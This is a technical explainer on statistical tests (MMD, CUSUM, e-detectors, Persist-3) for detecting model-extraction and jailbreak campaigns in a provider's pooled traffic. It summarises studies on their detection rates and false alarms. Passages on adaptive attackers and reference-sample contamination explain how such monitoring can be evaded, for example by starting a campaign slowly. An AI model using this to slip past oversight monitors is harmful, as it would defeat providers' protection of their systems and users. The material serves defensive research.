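Larger samples take more computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of prompts. Two samples of 1,500 prompts each contain about 4.5 million pairs. The detector needs to calculate their similarities only once, since shuffling the labels just changes which similarities go into which average. The algorithm in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) works this way. Gretton and colleagues mention approximations whose computation grows only in proportion to the sample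 size, and *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) combines permutations with another approximation.

A provider that tests thousands of windows can avoid the shuffling by calculating a threshold once, in advance. It draws many pairs of samples from its benign traffic, calculates MMD² for each pair and takes the 95th percentile as the threshold. It can then use that threshold for every window of the same size.

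Both methods treat prompts as independent draws, but real prompts from the same source are often related. One person may send thirty related messages in an hour, and one company's script may send thousands. A window with a few heavy users differs from the reference sample more than a random selection of stored prompts would. A threshold based on random selections is therefore too low and causes false alarms. Calibrating on whole past windows, such as one Tuesday morning against another, is safer, as is limiting how many prompts each account contributes.

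### A test on simulated extraction traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests MMD on simulated traffic, using sentence embeddings rather than activations. Model extraction means querying a model to train a copy of it, as in the distillation campaigns described earlier. Each of the fourteen test cases pairs queries from a published type of extraction attack with a set of normal queries. In thirteen cases, the normal queries come from research datasets of text such as film reviews, news articles and reading-comprehension questions. The fourteenth uses medical questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

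For each pair, the researchers kept 80% of the normal queries as the reference sample and held back the rest to measure false positives. They compared each 1,500-query window with twenty random reference batches of the same size and averaged the twenty MMD² values. They averaged four kernels, with bandwidths from 0.5 to 4 times the median heuristic's. The threshold was the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between benign batches. They tested each pair on 50 benign windows, 50 windows of pure attack traffic and 50 at each of several attack shares, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

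The detector raised an alarm on 0.3% of benign windows. It caught every window with at least a quarter of its queries from the attack, 93.7% of windows at an attack share of 10%, and 59.0% at 5%. The same queries were hard to judge one at a time. Given one attack query and one normal one, the Mahalanobis distance ranked the attack query as more unusual only 70% of the time. DATE, a neural network trained to spot anomalous text, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

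The average of 59% conceals large differences between pairs. The table gives some of them.

| Attack queries | Normal queries | Detected at 5% share | Detected at 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions in a fixed template | plain SQuAD questions | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia-derived text (MeaeQ attack) | film reviews (IMDB) | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia-derived text (MeaeQ attack) | news articles | 28% | 99% |
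| generated medical questions | medical questions from WildChat | 47% | 100% |
| random words | SQuAD questions | 86% | 100% |
| Wikipedia text | SQuAD questions | 4% | 61% |
| random words | BoolQ questions | 91% | 100% |
| Wikipedia text | BoolQ questions | 4% | 51% |

SQuAD and BoolQ are sets of questions about passages of text, largely from Wikipedia. If a model normally handles such questions, an attacker who sends it Wikipedia text is hard to tell from normal users, while one who sends random words is easy to spot. In the template case, which is the closest to the data-analyst campaign, the detector caught every window, even though the underlying questions came from the same dataset as the normal ones.

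These conditions are easier than a real service in two ways. Traffic to a general-purpose model mixes film reviews, encyclopedia text and medical questions, so most of these attacks would stand out less. The attacks also make up a large share of the traffic here, whereas even Alibaba's operation at its peak would have made up only about 3% of a service with 100 million prompts a day. Such a detector therefore depends on first dividing the traffic into smaller groups.

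Larger windows greatly improved detection. When Liu and colleagues increased the window from 100 to 1,500 queries on five of the pairs, detection rose from 1.2% to 74.4% at an attack share of 5%, and from 4.8% to 93.6% at 10%. The false positive rate per window stayed at or below 1.2% throughout. The choice of embedding model mattered less, but detection at a 5% share still ranged from 52% to 72% across five models. The study doesn't show what detection rate activations would give, and it could fall outside that range.

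#### Why there were so few false alarms

With a threshold at the 95th percentile of benign comparisons, about 5% of benign windows should raise an alarm. Only 0.3% did, or about six of the 2,100. The study does not explain the difference, but it may come from how the scores are computed. Each comparison used to set the threshold involves just two random batches, so it contains chance variation from both. A tested window's score is averaged over twenty reference batches, which cancels most of the variation from the reference side.

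If the batches are independent and equal in size, this averaging reduces the standard deviation of a benign window's score to about 54% of its value for a single comparison. A threshold 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for single comparisons is then about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean for averaged scores. A normally distributed score would exceed that threshold about 0.1% of the time. MMD² has a longer upper tail, so 0.3% is roughly what one would expect.

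The researchers' sensitivity check supports this inference. When they compared each window with a single reference batch, 5.3% of benign windows raised an alarm, almost exactly the nominal rate. The figure was 0.3% with five batches, 1.1% with ten, and 0.3% with twenty.

So the detector was much stricter than its nominal setting, which made it miss some attacks. If the provider also used averaged scores to set the threshold, the false positive rate would be closer to 5% and the detector would catch more attacks. On the five pairs mentioned above, lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, and the false positive rate from 0% to 1.6% of windows.

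At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a service with 100 million prompts a day would fill about 67,000 windows of 1,500 prompts and get about 200 false alarms a day. Repeated tests therefore need a stricter threshold or a different kind of test. Computing power is less of an obstacle. The full procedure, including the embeddings, took 1.3 seconds per window, so a single machine of the same kind could process a day of that traffic in about 24 hours.

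#### The six baselines

Liu and colleagues adapted six existing detectors to the same windows and embeddings. Three of them average scores across queries. The first uses each query's Mahalanobis distance from benign traffic, the second uses pseudo-class energy, which measures how poorly a query fits any cluster of benign queries, and the third uses DATE's anomaly scores. The other three measure how the queries in a window relate to each other. PRADA uses the distances between nearest neighbours, SEAT counts very similar pairs, and CAP measures how much of the embedding space the queries cover.

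| Detector | Benign windows flagged | Detected at 5% share | Detected at 10% share | Detected at 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% |

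MMD has by far the best balance of detection and false alarms on average, but the Mahalanobis detector clearly beat it on some pairs of attack and benign text. When Wikipedia-derived attack text made up 5% of a window of news articles, the Mahalanobis detector caught 98.7% of windows with 0.7% false positives, while MMD caught 28%. With the same attack among posts from a hate-speech dataset, the Mahalanobis detector caught 99.3% with no false positives, while MMD caught 54%.

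Many of the Mahalanobis detector's false alarms come from a few runs. On the medical pair, it flagged every benign window in one of the three runs and none in the other two. The cause seems to be a poorly estimated covariance matrix. If so, more reference data or stronger shrinkage might remove much of the gap.

The researchers also found that four of the baselines, PRADA, SEAT, CAP and DATE, worked much better when they flagged unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. SEAT's average detection rate rose from 34% to 78%. A detector needs to check in both directions because a campaign that repeats a template makes a window more uniform than usual, while one that sends random words or text from across Wikipedia makes it more varied.

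#### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose queries that look more like normal traffic. Liu and colleagues tested this on one of the fourteen pairs, an attack on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One version of the attack penalised queries that raised MMD, and the other picked queries close to the benign region.

| Attack | Detected at 5% share | Detected at 10% share or more | Accuracy of the copied model |
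|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% |
| With MMD penalty | 70% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Close to benign region | 78% | 100% | 67.1% |

Both versions reduced detection slightly but made the copy much worse. The copy lost around a third of its accuracy above guessing, which would get about half the reviews right. This is encouraging for the defence, but these attackers only selected queries from an existing pool. The researchers point out that stronger attackers could paraphrase their queries or search larger pools, which might reduce the loss. The operators who relayed ordinary customers' questions to Claude would not have needed to disguise their queries.

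#### When the reference sample contains attacks

The reference sample is believed to be benign but may contain attacks. To test how this would affect detection, the researchers added attack queries to the sample and recalculated the threshold. The figures below are the percentages of windows that raised an alarm.

| Attack share in the reference sample | Clean windows | Windows with 5% attack share | Windows with 10% attack share |
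|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The alarm rate depends on the gap between the share of attacks in a window of traffic and the share in the reference. When the shares match, almost no windows raise an alarm. When they differ by five percentage points, between 57% and 63% of windows do, whichever share is larger, and at ten points at least 90% do. This is because MMD² is proportional to the square of the gap.

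The comparison cannot detect a campaign that was already running when the provider collected its reference sample, as long as the campaign keeps the same share of traffic. If the campaign then stops, the provider gets many false alarms on clean windows. An attacker could exploit this by starting slowly enough for its prompts to enter the reference sample. Contaminating just 1% of the reference sample halved detection of a campaign that made up 5% of traffic, without increasing false alarms, which might have warned the provider.

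### Which differences each test finds

MMD is one of several batch tests, which differ in the changes they detect easily. The table assumes a properly set threshold for each test.

| Test | Finds easily | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | a shift of the whole distribution, or a cluster about as wide as the bandwidth | structure much finer than the bandwidth |
| Nearest-neighbour test | changes in spread and in local density | a small, even shift of everything |
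| Classifier-based test | a difference that many prompts share, even a complicated one | a rare attack with few examples to learn from |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | any sizeable change in the distribution of a single score | a change that the score does not reflect, or one in the extreme tail |

A nearest-neighbour test pools the two samples and finds each point's nearest neighbour. If the samples are equally large and come from the same distribution, about half the points will have a neighbour from their own sample. A higher proportion suggests that the samples occupy different regions. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a version that counts only the reference points whose neighbours are also reference points, and compares it with MMD on artificial data with up to 2,500 dimensions and 250 points per sample. MMD was better when the two distributions had different means.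 ASK-NN was better when one was more spread out than the other, with MMD second. An older nearest-neighbour test that counts both samples lost almost all its ability to detect the change in spread.

A nearest-neighbour test can also miss a small cluster. Suppose a window of 1,500 prompts contains 75 near-copies and the reference sample is equally large. The copies are each other's nearest neighbours, and the other prompts' nearest neighbours are mostly not copies. ASK-NN's count would rise from about 750 to 769, but by the paper's variance formula, chance moves it by around 20. Counting several neighbours for each prompt instead of one would strengthen the signal.

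Zakharov and colleagues also had trouble setting a threshold. On sentence embeddings of human and GPT-4 writing, the formula for their test's false positive rate did not hold, and they had to shuffle labels to get close to the intended 5%. They also used the test to detect invented answers by comparing the activations of a prompt's tokens with those of the response's tokens. It ranked an invented answer above a sound one between 54% and 78% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The test can therefore run on activations, but these results come from comparisons within a single exchange and are little evidence of how well it would work on pooled traffic.

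A classifier-based test trains a model to tell window prompts from reference prompts, then checks it on held-out prompts. If the model does better than guessing, the samples differ. *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, a practical guide to the method, suggests concluding that the data have changed when the classifier ranks a new example above an old one at least 60% of the time. This threshold is far too strict for detecting a campaign. Even a classifier that recognised every attack prompt could only guess about the rest of the window, so it would score 52.5% if attacks made up 5% of the window and would reach 60% only if they made up 20%.

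A threshold based on chance variation would do better. With 1,500 held-out prompts from each sample, the score varies by about one percentage point, so 52.5% would be a noticeable result. But the classifier must learn what the attack looks like from a few examples, which have the same label as the benign prompts around them. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the general weakness of classifier tests, which work well when anomalies are plentiful but lose performance when they are rare.

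The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one number per prompt, such as a probe score. For every possible score, it calculates the fraction of each sample at or below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two fractions. Small campaigns are hard to find because this difference cannot exceed the attack share. In the first section's example, where attack scores average 2 and benign scores average 0, a 5% attack share produces a largest difference of 0.034. With 1,500 prompts in each sample, the threshold at the 5% significance level is 0.050, so the test would usually miss the campaign. Comparing the two averages would usually catch it, since the shift of 0.1 is 2.7 standard errors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more useful when the distribution of scores changes shape but its average stays the same.

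A provider could also run the test separately on each of 64 stored coordinates. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5% of windows, it would have to raise the threshold from 0.050 to 0.072. These tests would still miss changes in how the coordinates vary together, such as the change caused by a cluster of prompts at (2, −2) in the previous section's example.

### Finding out what has changed

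An alarm that shows only that the window differs from the reference leaves the analyst with 1,500 prompts to read. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shifts in data, treats identifying the samples responsible as part of the task. MMD can help with this. For each prompt, the detector subtracts the average similarity to the reference sample from the average similarity to the window. Prompts with the highest values lie where the window is unusually dense, so a repeated template should rank near the top.

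A test can also learn a direction in activation space along which the samples differ. A simple way is to split both samples in half and use the first halves to calculate

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations of the window and the reference sample, and Σ is the covariance matrix. This works like a linear probe, with weights w, that nobody trained on examples of harm. The detector then scores the second halves with w and tests whether their averages differ. Using fresh data for this is essential. In a space with thousands of dimensions, there is always some direction in which two finite samples differ, even if both are benign. If the second halves confirm the difference, the analyst gets the direction together with the prompts that score highest along it.

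A single direction works well for detecting a shift in the mean, but a campaign may be a small cluster surrounded by ordinary prompts. Grosso and colleagues designed their test, SPARKER, for that case. It learns a function that is near zero where the two samples are equally dense and positive where the window is denser than the reference. It builds this function from a few Gaussian bumps, five by default in high dimensions. The bumps start wide, so that training can detect a suspicious region anywhere in the space, and then narrow to locate it precisely. They also repel each other, so that different bumps can fit separate anomalies. Training always finds some difference, even in clean samples. The researchers therefore repeated it on hundreds of clean samples and raised an alarm only for a result larger than those samples usually gave.

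They tested it on sentence embeddings of text. Each sample had 1,000 lines of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, with 2% to 20% of them replaced by lines a language model generated when asked for lines of the poem. When 5% of the lines were replaced, the test flagged almost every such sample, with a false positive rate of 5% on clean samples. It detected the replacements at least five times as often as any other test they tried, including MMD and nearest-neighbour tests.

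The output was also easy to interpret. The most suspicious lines fell into two groups, each with its own opening phrase. One phrase, "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), never occurs in the poem. The other is Dante's, but the model repeatedly followed it with invented text. An analyst looking for a campaign would want a similar result, a few example prompts with an obvious common feature. The language model's repetition helped, and a campaign that varied its wording would give the bumps less to fit. Simulated poetry is also far more uniform than the traffic of a large service.

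*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the same general idea to a model's activations. Its test needs only an attack-free reference sample, and it returns an anomaly score and the features in activation space that carry the attack signal. On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The abstract gives no detection rates, attack shares or window sizes, so the result can't be compared with the 59% that Liu and colleagues obtained with embeddings.

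The features in that study also separated the jailbreaks into two groups, direct requests and requests wrapped in some kind of scaffolding. The directions of the two groups in activation space were almost at right angles, so a linear probe aligned with one group would hardly react to the other, while a test that learns several features can detect both. This result also contradicts the view that a single direction governs whether a model refuses.

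The same two groups also appear in benign prompts, so a popular, harmless app that wraps its users' messages in scaffolding could shift such a feature just as an attack would. The analyst would still have to read some of the prompts to tell which had happened.

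## Watching a stream for a change

The false positive rate of a two-sample test applies to a single comparison, but a provider has to repeat it for as long as prompts arrive. If 5% of benign windows raise an alarm and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% after 20 windows and 99% after 90. Even the much stricter MMD detector in the previous section would raise about 200 false alarms a day on a large service.

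Testing more often produces more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on scores from a language model that judges the quality of another system's replies. The task was to detect when the judging model itself had changed, using streams of scores from public evaluation datasets. A common method, which compares the latest scores with a baseline at the 5% level and repeats the test after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. A sequential test, which allows for the repeated checking, raised one on 3%. On the first dataset, it also detected 97% of changes, compared with 73% for the repeated test.

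The provider could cut those 200 false alarms a day to one by raising each test's threshold to about 4.2 standard errors above the benign average. But suppose a campaign raises the statistic by one standard error in every window. Only about one window in 1,300 would cross the threshold, even though 25 such windows together amount to a shift of five standard errors. Unlike a fixed-size test, which discards this evidence at the end of each window, a sequential method carries it forward.

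A change point is the moment when the distribution behind a stream changes. Statisticians judge a detector by its average run length, the mean number of prompts between false alarms when nothing has changed, and its detection delay, the number of prompts between the change and the alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring deployed models in these terms and lists adversarial use among the changes to look for. Other work, such as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), applies the same methods within a single reply rather than across many prompts.

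### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

The best-known sequential method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory quality control. Inspectors at the time used charts that flagged any measurement more than three standard deviations from the mean. According to TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, these charts were poor at detecting small, lasting shifts. Page's method adds up the deviations instead of judging each one separately.

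With f₀ for the distribution of scores before the change and f₁ for the distribution after it, the running total after prompt n is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)])

The logarithm is positive when the score xₙ is more likely under f₁ and negative when it is more likely under f₀. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the change raises their mean from 0 to δ, the logarithm equals δ(x − δ/2). Dividing everything by δ gives a simpler form, with z for the score and k for half the shift:

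W = max(0, W + z − k)

Setting k to 0.5 therefore tunes the detector to a shift of one standard deviation. The table shows seven scores processed with this setting and an alarm threshold of 4.

| Prompt | Score z | z − k | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
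| 7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The alarm comes at the seventh score, although no single score exceeds 2. The total was last at zero after the second score, so the estimated onset is the third, and an analyst can start reading the logs there. But a threshold of 4 is too low for a busy service, because the total would cross it about once every 340 prompts on benign traffic.

The reset at zero keeps a long quiet period from hiding a later attack. Without it, a thousand benign scores averaging 0 would bring the total down to −500. If a campaign then raised the average score to 1, the total would take another thousand prompts to get back to zero.

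A real campaign changes only a small part of the traffic, so f₁ is a mixture of benign and attack scores. In the first section's example, attack scores average 2 and the attack share is 0.1%. A prompt that scores 0 lowers the CUSUM total by 0.0009, one that scores 3.09 raises it by 0.06, and one that scores 4 raises it by 0.34. CUSUM therefore gives most weight to rare high scores, much as counting flags does, but it doesn't need a fixed cut-off.

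When f₀ and f₁ are both known, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give this result along with a close relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)

For every possible starting point, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure calculates how much better f₁ fits the scores since then. R is the sum of these likelihood ratios, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. On the seven scores above, R reaches 57 at the sixth score. The CUSUM threshold of 4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e⁴, or about 55, so with an equivalent threshold Shiryaev–Roberts would raise the alarm one prompt earlier than CUSUM. It would also raise more false alarms, since the sum is never smaller than its largest term.

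Both recursions store only one number and update it with a trivial calculation for each prompt. Their weakness is that they require f₁, and a provider rarely knows in advance how a new campaign's prompts will score.

### Detectors that need no model of the attack

Shin and colleagues' e-detectors replace the likelihood ratio with a bet. A hypothetical gambler stakes one new unit on every prompt and leaves all winnings in the game. Each bet is fair or unfavourable as long as the traffic is benign, so after n prompts the gambler has staked n units and has, on average, at most n. A much larger fortune is therefore evidence that the traffic has changed.

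Suppose a probe gives every prompt a score x between 0 and 1, and benign prompts average at most 0.02. The detector can update its total M like this:

M = (1 + M) × [1 + λ(x − 0.02)]

λ sets the size of the bet. If the average score is at most 0.02, the factor in square brackets averages at most 1, regardless of how the scores are distributed. With λ = 1, a score of 0 multiplies the total by 0.98 and a score of 1 multiplies it by 1.98.

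An e-detector is any such non-negative total M whose expected value under benign traffic never exceeds the expected number of prompts so far, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. If the provider raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α. This is because M is at least 1/α at a false alarm, and its expected value there is at most the expected number of prompts, so that number must be at least 1/α too. To average at most one false alarm per 100 million prompts, the provider sets the threshold at 100 million.

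This guarantee doesn't require a model of the attack, a simulation to find the threshold, or independent prompts. In the example, the expected score of the next prompt, given everything before it, only has to stay at or below 0.02. That suits real traffic, in which one person may send many related prompts, but the limit must cover the hour when benign scores average highest. If benign scores average 0.01 at night, a campaign could double that average without exceeding the limit.

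The size of the bet, λ, still affects how quickly the detector catches a change. Suppose all scores are 0 or 1 and a campaign raises the average from 0.02 to 0.04. With λ = 1, a unit stake typically grows by about 0.8% per prompt. With λ = 5, it shrinks by about 3% per prompt, because the frequent small losses outweigh the rare large wins. Since an average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, the provider can run several with different values of λ and apply the threshold to their average, instead of guessing the right value.

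Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before the change was −1 or lower. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

A detector can have a long average run length and still usually raise a false alarm early. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm at the first prompt 99% of the time, and otherwise waits for 10 billion prompts, has an average run length of about 100 million. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors avoid this problem, because an e-detector with a threshold of b has at most a t/b chance of a false alarm within the first t prompts. A threshold of 100 million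 therefore gives at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in the first million prompts.

The example also requires the provider to specify what benign traffic looks like, here through the limit of 0.02. The detector in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement by allowing normal traffic to follow any distribution in a broad class. For each distribution, it adds up the evidence against that distribution from every possible starting point, then keeps the smallest of these sums. It raises an alarm only when even the best-fitting distribution is a poor description of the whole stream. The average run length is still at least the threshold, and the t/b limit still holds.

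This detector can find a rise or fall in the average, and the direction doesn't have to be specified in advance. It can't find a campaign that has been running since monitoring began, because that campaign is part of the baseline. Most of the paper also assumes that prompts are independent and identically distributed until the change. Under that assumption, any lasting change counts as one to detect, even if it is harmless.

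For a service that runs for years, limiting the rate of false alarms is more practical than limiting the chance of ever raising one. Saha and Ramdas give a version that limits that chance, say to 5%, but it needs more evidence the longer the stream has run before the attack.

### Running a kernel test on a stream

The detectors so far follow a single score, but MMD can also run sequentially. The simplest way is to take two new prompts, x and x′, and two stored benign ones, y and y′, and calculate

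h = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y)

This value averages zero if the new and stored prompts come from the same distribution, and MMD² otherwise. The detector subtracts a small allowance from each value and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total would go negative. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) proposes a detector of this kind, which needs stored benign samples but no formula for either distribution.

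This method is poor at detecting small clusters because it compares few pairs. In the previous section's data-analyst example, a 5% attack share produced an MMD² of 0.00175. If h has a standard deviation of 0.3, the accumulated shift takes about 59,000 prompts to match the typical size of the accumulated noise. A full MMD test uses every pair. With 1,500 new prompts and 1,500 stored ones, its chance variation would be about 0.0003, so the same shift would be about six standard deviations.

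This is a strong argument for calculating MMD on blocks and accumulating the results, as *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) does. Its version of MMD includes each point's similarity to itself, so the running total would rise even without an attack unless the detector subtracted an allowance.

Using blocks again raises the question of how long a window should be. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) summarises a detector by Wei and Xie that compares recent windows of several lengths with blocks of benign data and uses the largest standardised result. Short windows can catch a sudden burst, and long ones can catch a weak but steady campaign. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection*, Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues (2022) reduce the computing resources this requires by grouping data into windows whose sizes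 grow exponentially, so memory grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length. If each window is twice the size of the one before, 27 windows are enough for 100 million prompts.

#### Betting on what has changed

A kernel statistic can also supply the bet in an e-detector. The detector learns a witness function from past prompts, which is high where recent traffic is denser than benign traffic. It then bets that the next prompt will have a higher value than a fresh benign prompt. If the traffic hasn't changed, the difference between the two values averages zero and the bet is fair. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) develops a sequential MMD test from this idea, and Shin and colleagues show how to turn it into an e-detector.

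The guarantee relies on a second stream that supplies a new benign prompt for every prompt under test. Few providers have one, because they can't be sure which of today's prompts are benign. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second stream with a fixed calibration set. At each step, the detector takes the witness function's value for the new item and subtracts the function's average over this set. Because that average is an estimate, the guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large set, but in the paper's experiments 30 items were enough to control false alarms.

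A set that small would not work for a campaign like the one in the first section. An average over 30 values is typically wrong by 0.18 standard deviations, about 90 times the shift of 0.002 that the campaign caused. The provider would need more than 250,000 stored prompts to bring the error below that shift.

Zhou and colleagues tested much larger changes, using text and image embeddings rather than activations. In one simulated stream of restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%. Detectors that learned what to look for as data arrived noticed changes faster than detectors with a fixed measure. Even a fixed detector given a description of the true change was slow, because the few example phrases used to describe it gave a poor direction in embedding space. A provider that relies on a written description of an expected attack to detect it may have the same difficulty.

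The study also used real AI drafts of clinical notes from a university hospital, with the clinicians' edits, covering 60 days before and after a known software update. The adaptive detectors were again faster. One of them had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the text and then tracked the answers. It was slower than the embedding-based version, but it showed that after the update, clinicians made fewer edits to restructure notes or remove redundant content. A similar list of questions could help an analyst find out what set off an alarm.

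### Detecting a new source of jailbreaks

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, ran sequential detectors on activations to tell whether a stream of jailbreak prompts comes from a known attack method or a new one. This question is narrower than whether an attack is under way. A switch from one known method to another should not raise an alarm, so an ordinary change-point detector would be unsuitable.

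Their main detector, Persist-3, reads each prompt's activations before the model replies and compresses them to at most 32 PCA coordinates. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt to each known source, meaning the prompts that one attack method produced against that model. These distances aren't comparable between sources, because some sources are more spread out than others. The detector therefore converts each distance into a conformal p-value, using n calibration prompts from the source:

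p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far from the source as the new prompt, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. When the new prompt and the calibration prompts come from the same source, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution of distances.

For each known source, Persist-3 averages −log p over the latest ten prompts. A high average means the source fits those prompts poorly. The detector takes the minimum of these averages, which is high only if every known source fits poorly. It raises an alarm when this minimum stays at or above a threshold for three consecutive prompts, so each decision depends only on the last 12 prompts.

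Requiring three crossings instead of one made the detector more sensitive. Known sources mostly caused isolated crossings, so ignoring those allowed a lower threshold. The researchers set a threshold for each rule and tested both on short streams, with 40 prompts from each source. The single-crossing rule detected 21% of new sources, and the three-crossing rule detected 47%.

The researchers compared Persist-3 with detectors that remember the whole stream. These take the largest p-value over the known sources at each step and update a Shiryaev–Roberts total:

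R = (1 + R) × [1 + λ(1 − 2p)]

Small p-values increase the total, and p-values above 0.5 reduce it. One version, SR-DKW, first raises every p-value slightly to allow for error in the calibration sample. SR-RAW uses the p-values as they are.

#### Results on simulated streams

The experiments covered 11 attack methods, four open models and two sets of harmful requests. In each of the 330 configurations, the researchers held out one method as the new source and treated the others as known. In the main comparison, every stream had 1,000 prompts, and the source changed at prompt 501. The researchers chose thresholds using only known sources, allowing alarms on at most 1% of validation streams with no change of source and at most 5% of those that switched between known sources.

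| Detector | Memory | Alarms on switches between known sources | New sources detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | last 12 prompts | 0.6% | 45.8% |
| SR-DKW | whole stream | 0.3% | 64.8% |
| SR-DKW, shortened | last 10 prompts | 0.3% | 37.7% |
| SR-RAW | whole stream | 0% | 72.0% |
| SR-RAW, shortened | last 10 prompts | 0.5% | 54.5% |

Persist-3 and the full SR-DKW raised no alarms on 1,835 test streams without a change, and the full SR-RAW raised eight. The gap in detection between Persist-3 and SR-DKW is uncertain because only 11 attack methods were available, and the 95% intervals overlap (34% to 63% and 49% to 79%). Shortening the memory of the same detector is a cleaner test of whether long memory helps. It sharply lowered detection for both SR versions, since weak evidence can take hundreds of prompts to add up.

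Long memory also makes the threshold harder to set. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers kept thresholds fixed and lengthened the streams from 40 to 1,000 prompts. The proportion of unchanged streams with a false alarm rose from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3 and from 0% to 14.8% for SR-DKW, so a false positive rate per stream is hard to interpret without the stream's length. With a threshold set on short streams, CUSUM raised an alarm on 99% of long streams that only switched between known sources, and with a threshold set on long streams, it detected no new sources.

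Persist-3's detection rate for a new method depended almost entirely on how far the method was from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 methods. This is not very surprising, because the researchers measured that separation with the same averages of −log p that trigger the alarm. Still, it means that a new method whose activations resemble those of a single known method is likely to go unnoticed, even if it differs greatly from all the others.

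On the study's short streams, Persist-3 detected 35% of new sources when activations were compressed to 8 PCA coordinates, 42% with 16, and 47% with either 32 or 64.

#### Adding the detectors to guardrails

Qian and colleagues then combined the detectors with MTK, the neighbour-tracking method mentioned earlier, and Prompt Guard 2, a separate classifier. Both are existing guardrails that judge one prompt at a time. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. The researchers replayed stored streams from 50 configurations, all with Llama 2. They counted how many originally successful attacks each combination would have stopped, assuming the review always worked.

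| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The extra detector can only add reviews, so the gains of 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points could not have been negative. Every 100 extra reviews stopped between 5.3 and 7.7 successful attacks. Such attacks made up 5.9% of all prompts in these streams, so reviewing the same number of prompts at random would probably have stopped about as many. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the alarm picks out the right prompts to review. The alarm is more plausibly useful for alerting the provider that a new attack method has appeared and that the guardrail needs updating.

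#### The missing benign traffic

The study's main limit is that its streams contain only attack prompts. Its false alarm rates therefore don't cover ordinary users, and something else must separate attacks from benign traffic before Persist-3 can run. A probe could do this, but it would also flag many benign prompts. At the first section's threshold of 3.09, only about one flagged prompt in eight belonged to the campaign. The provider could treat benign false positives as one more known source, but they would still be mixed in with the attacks.

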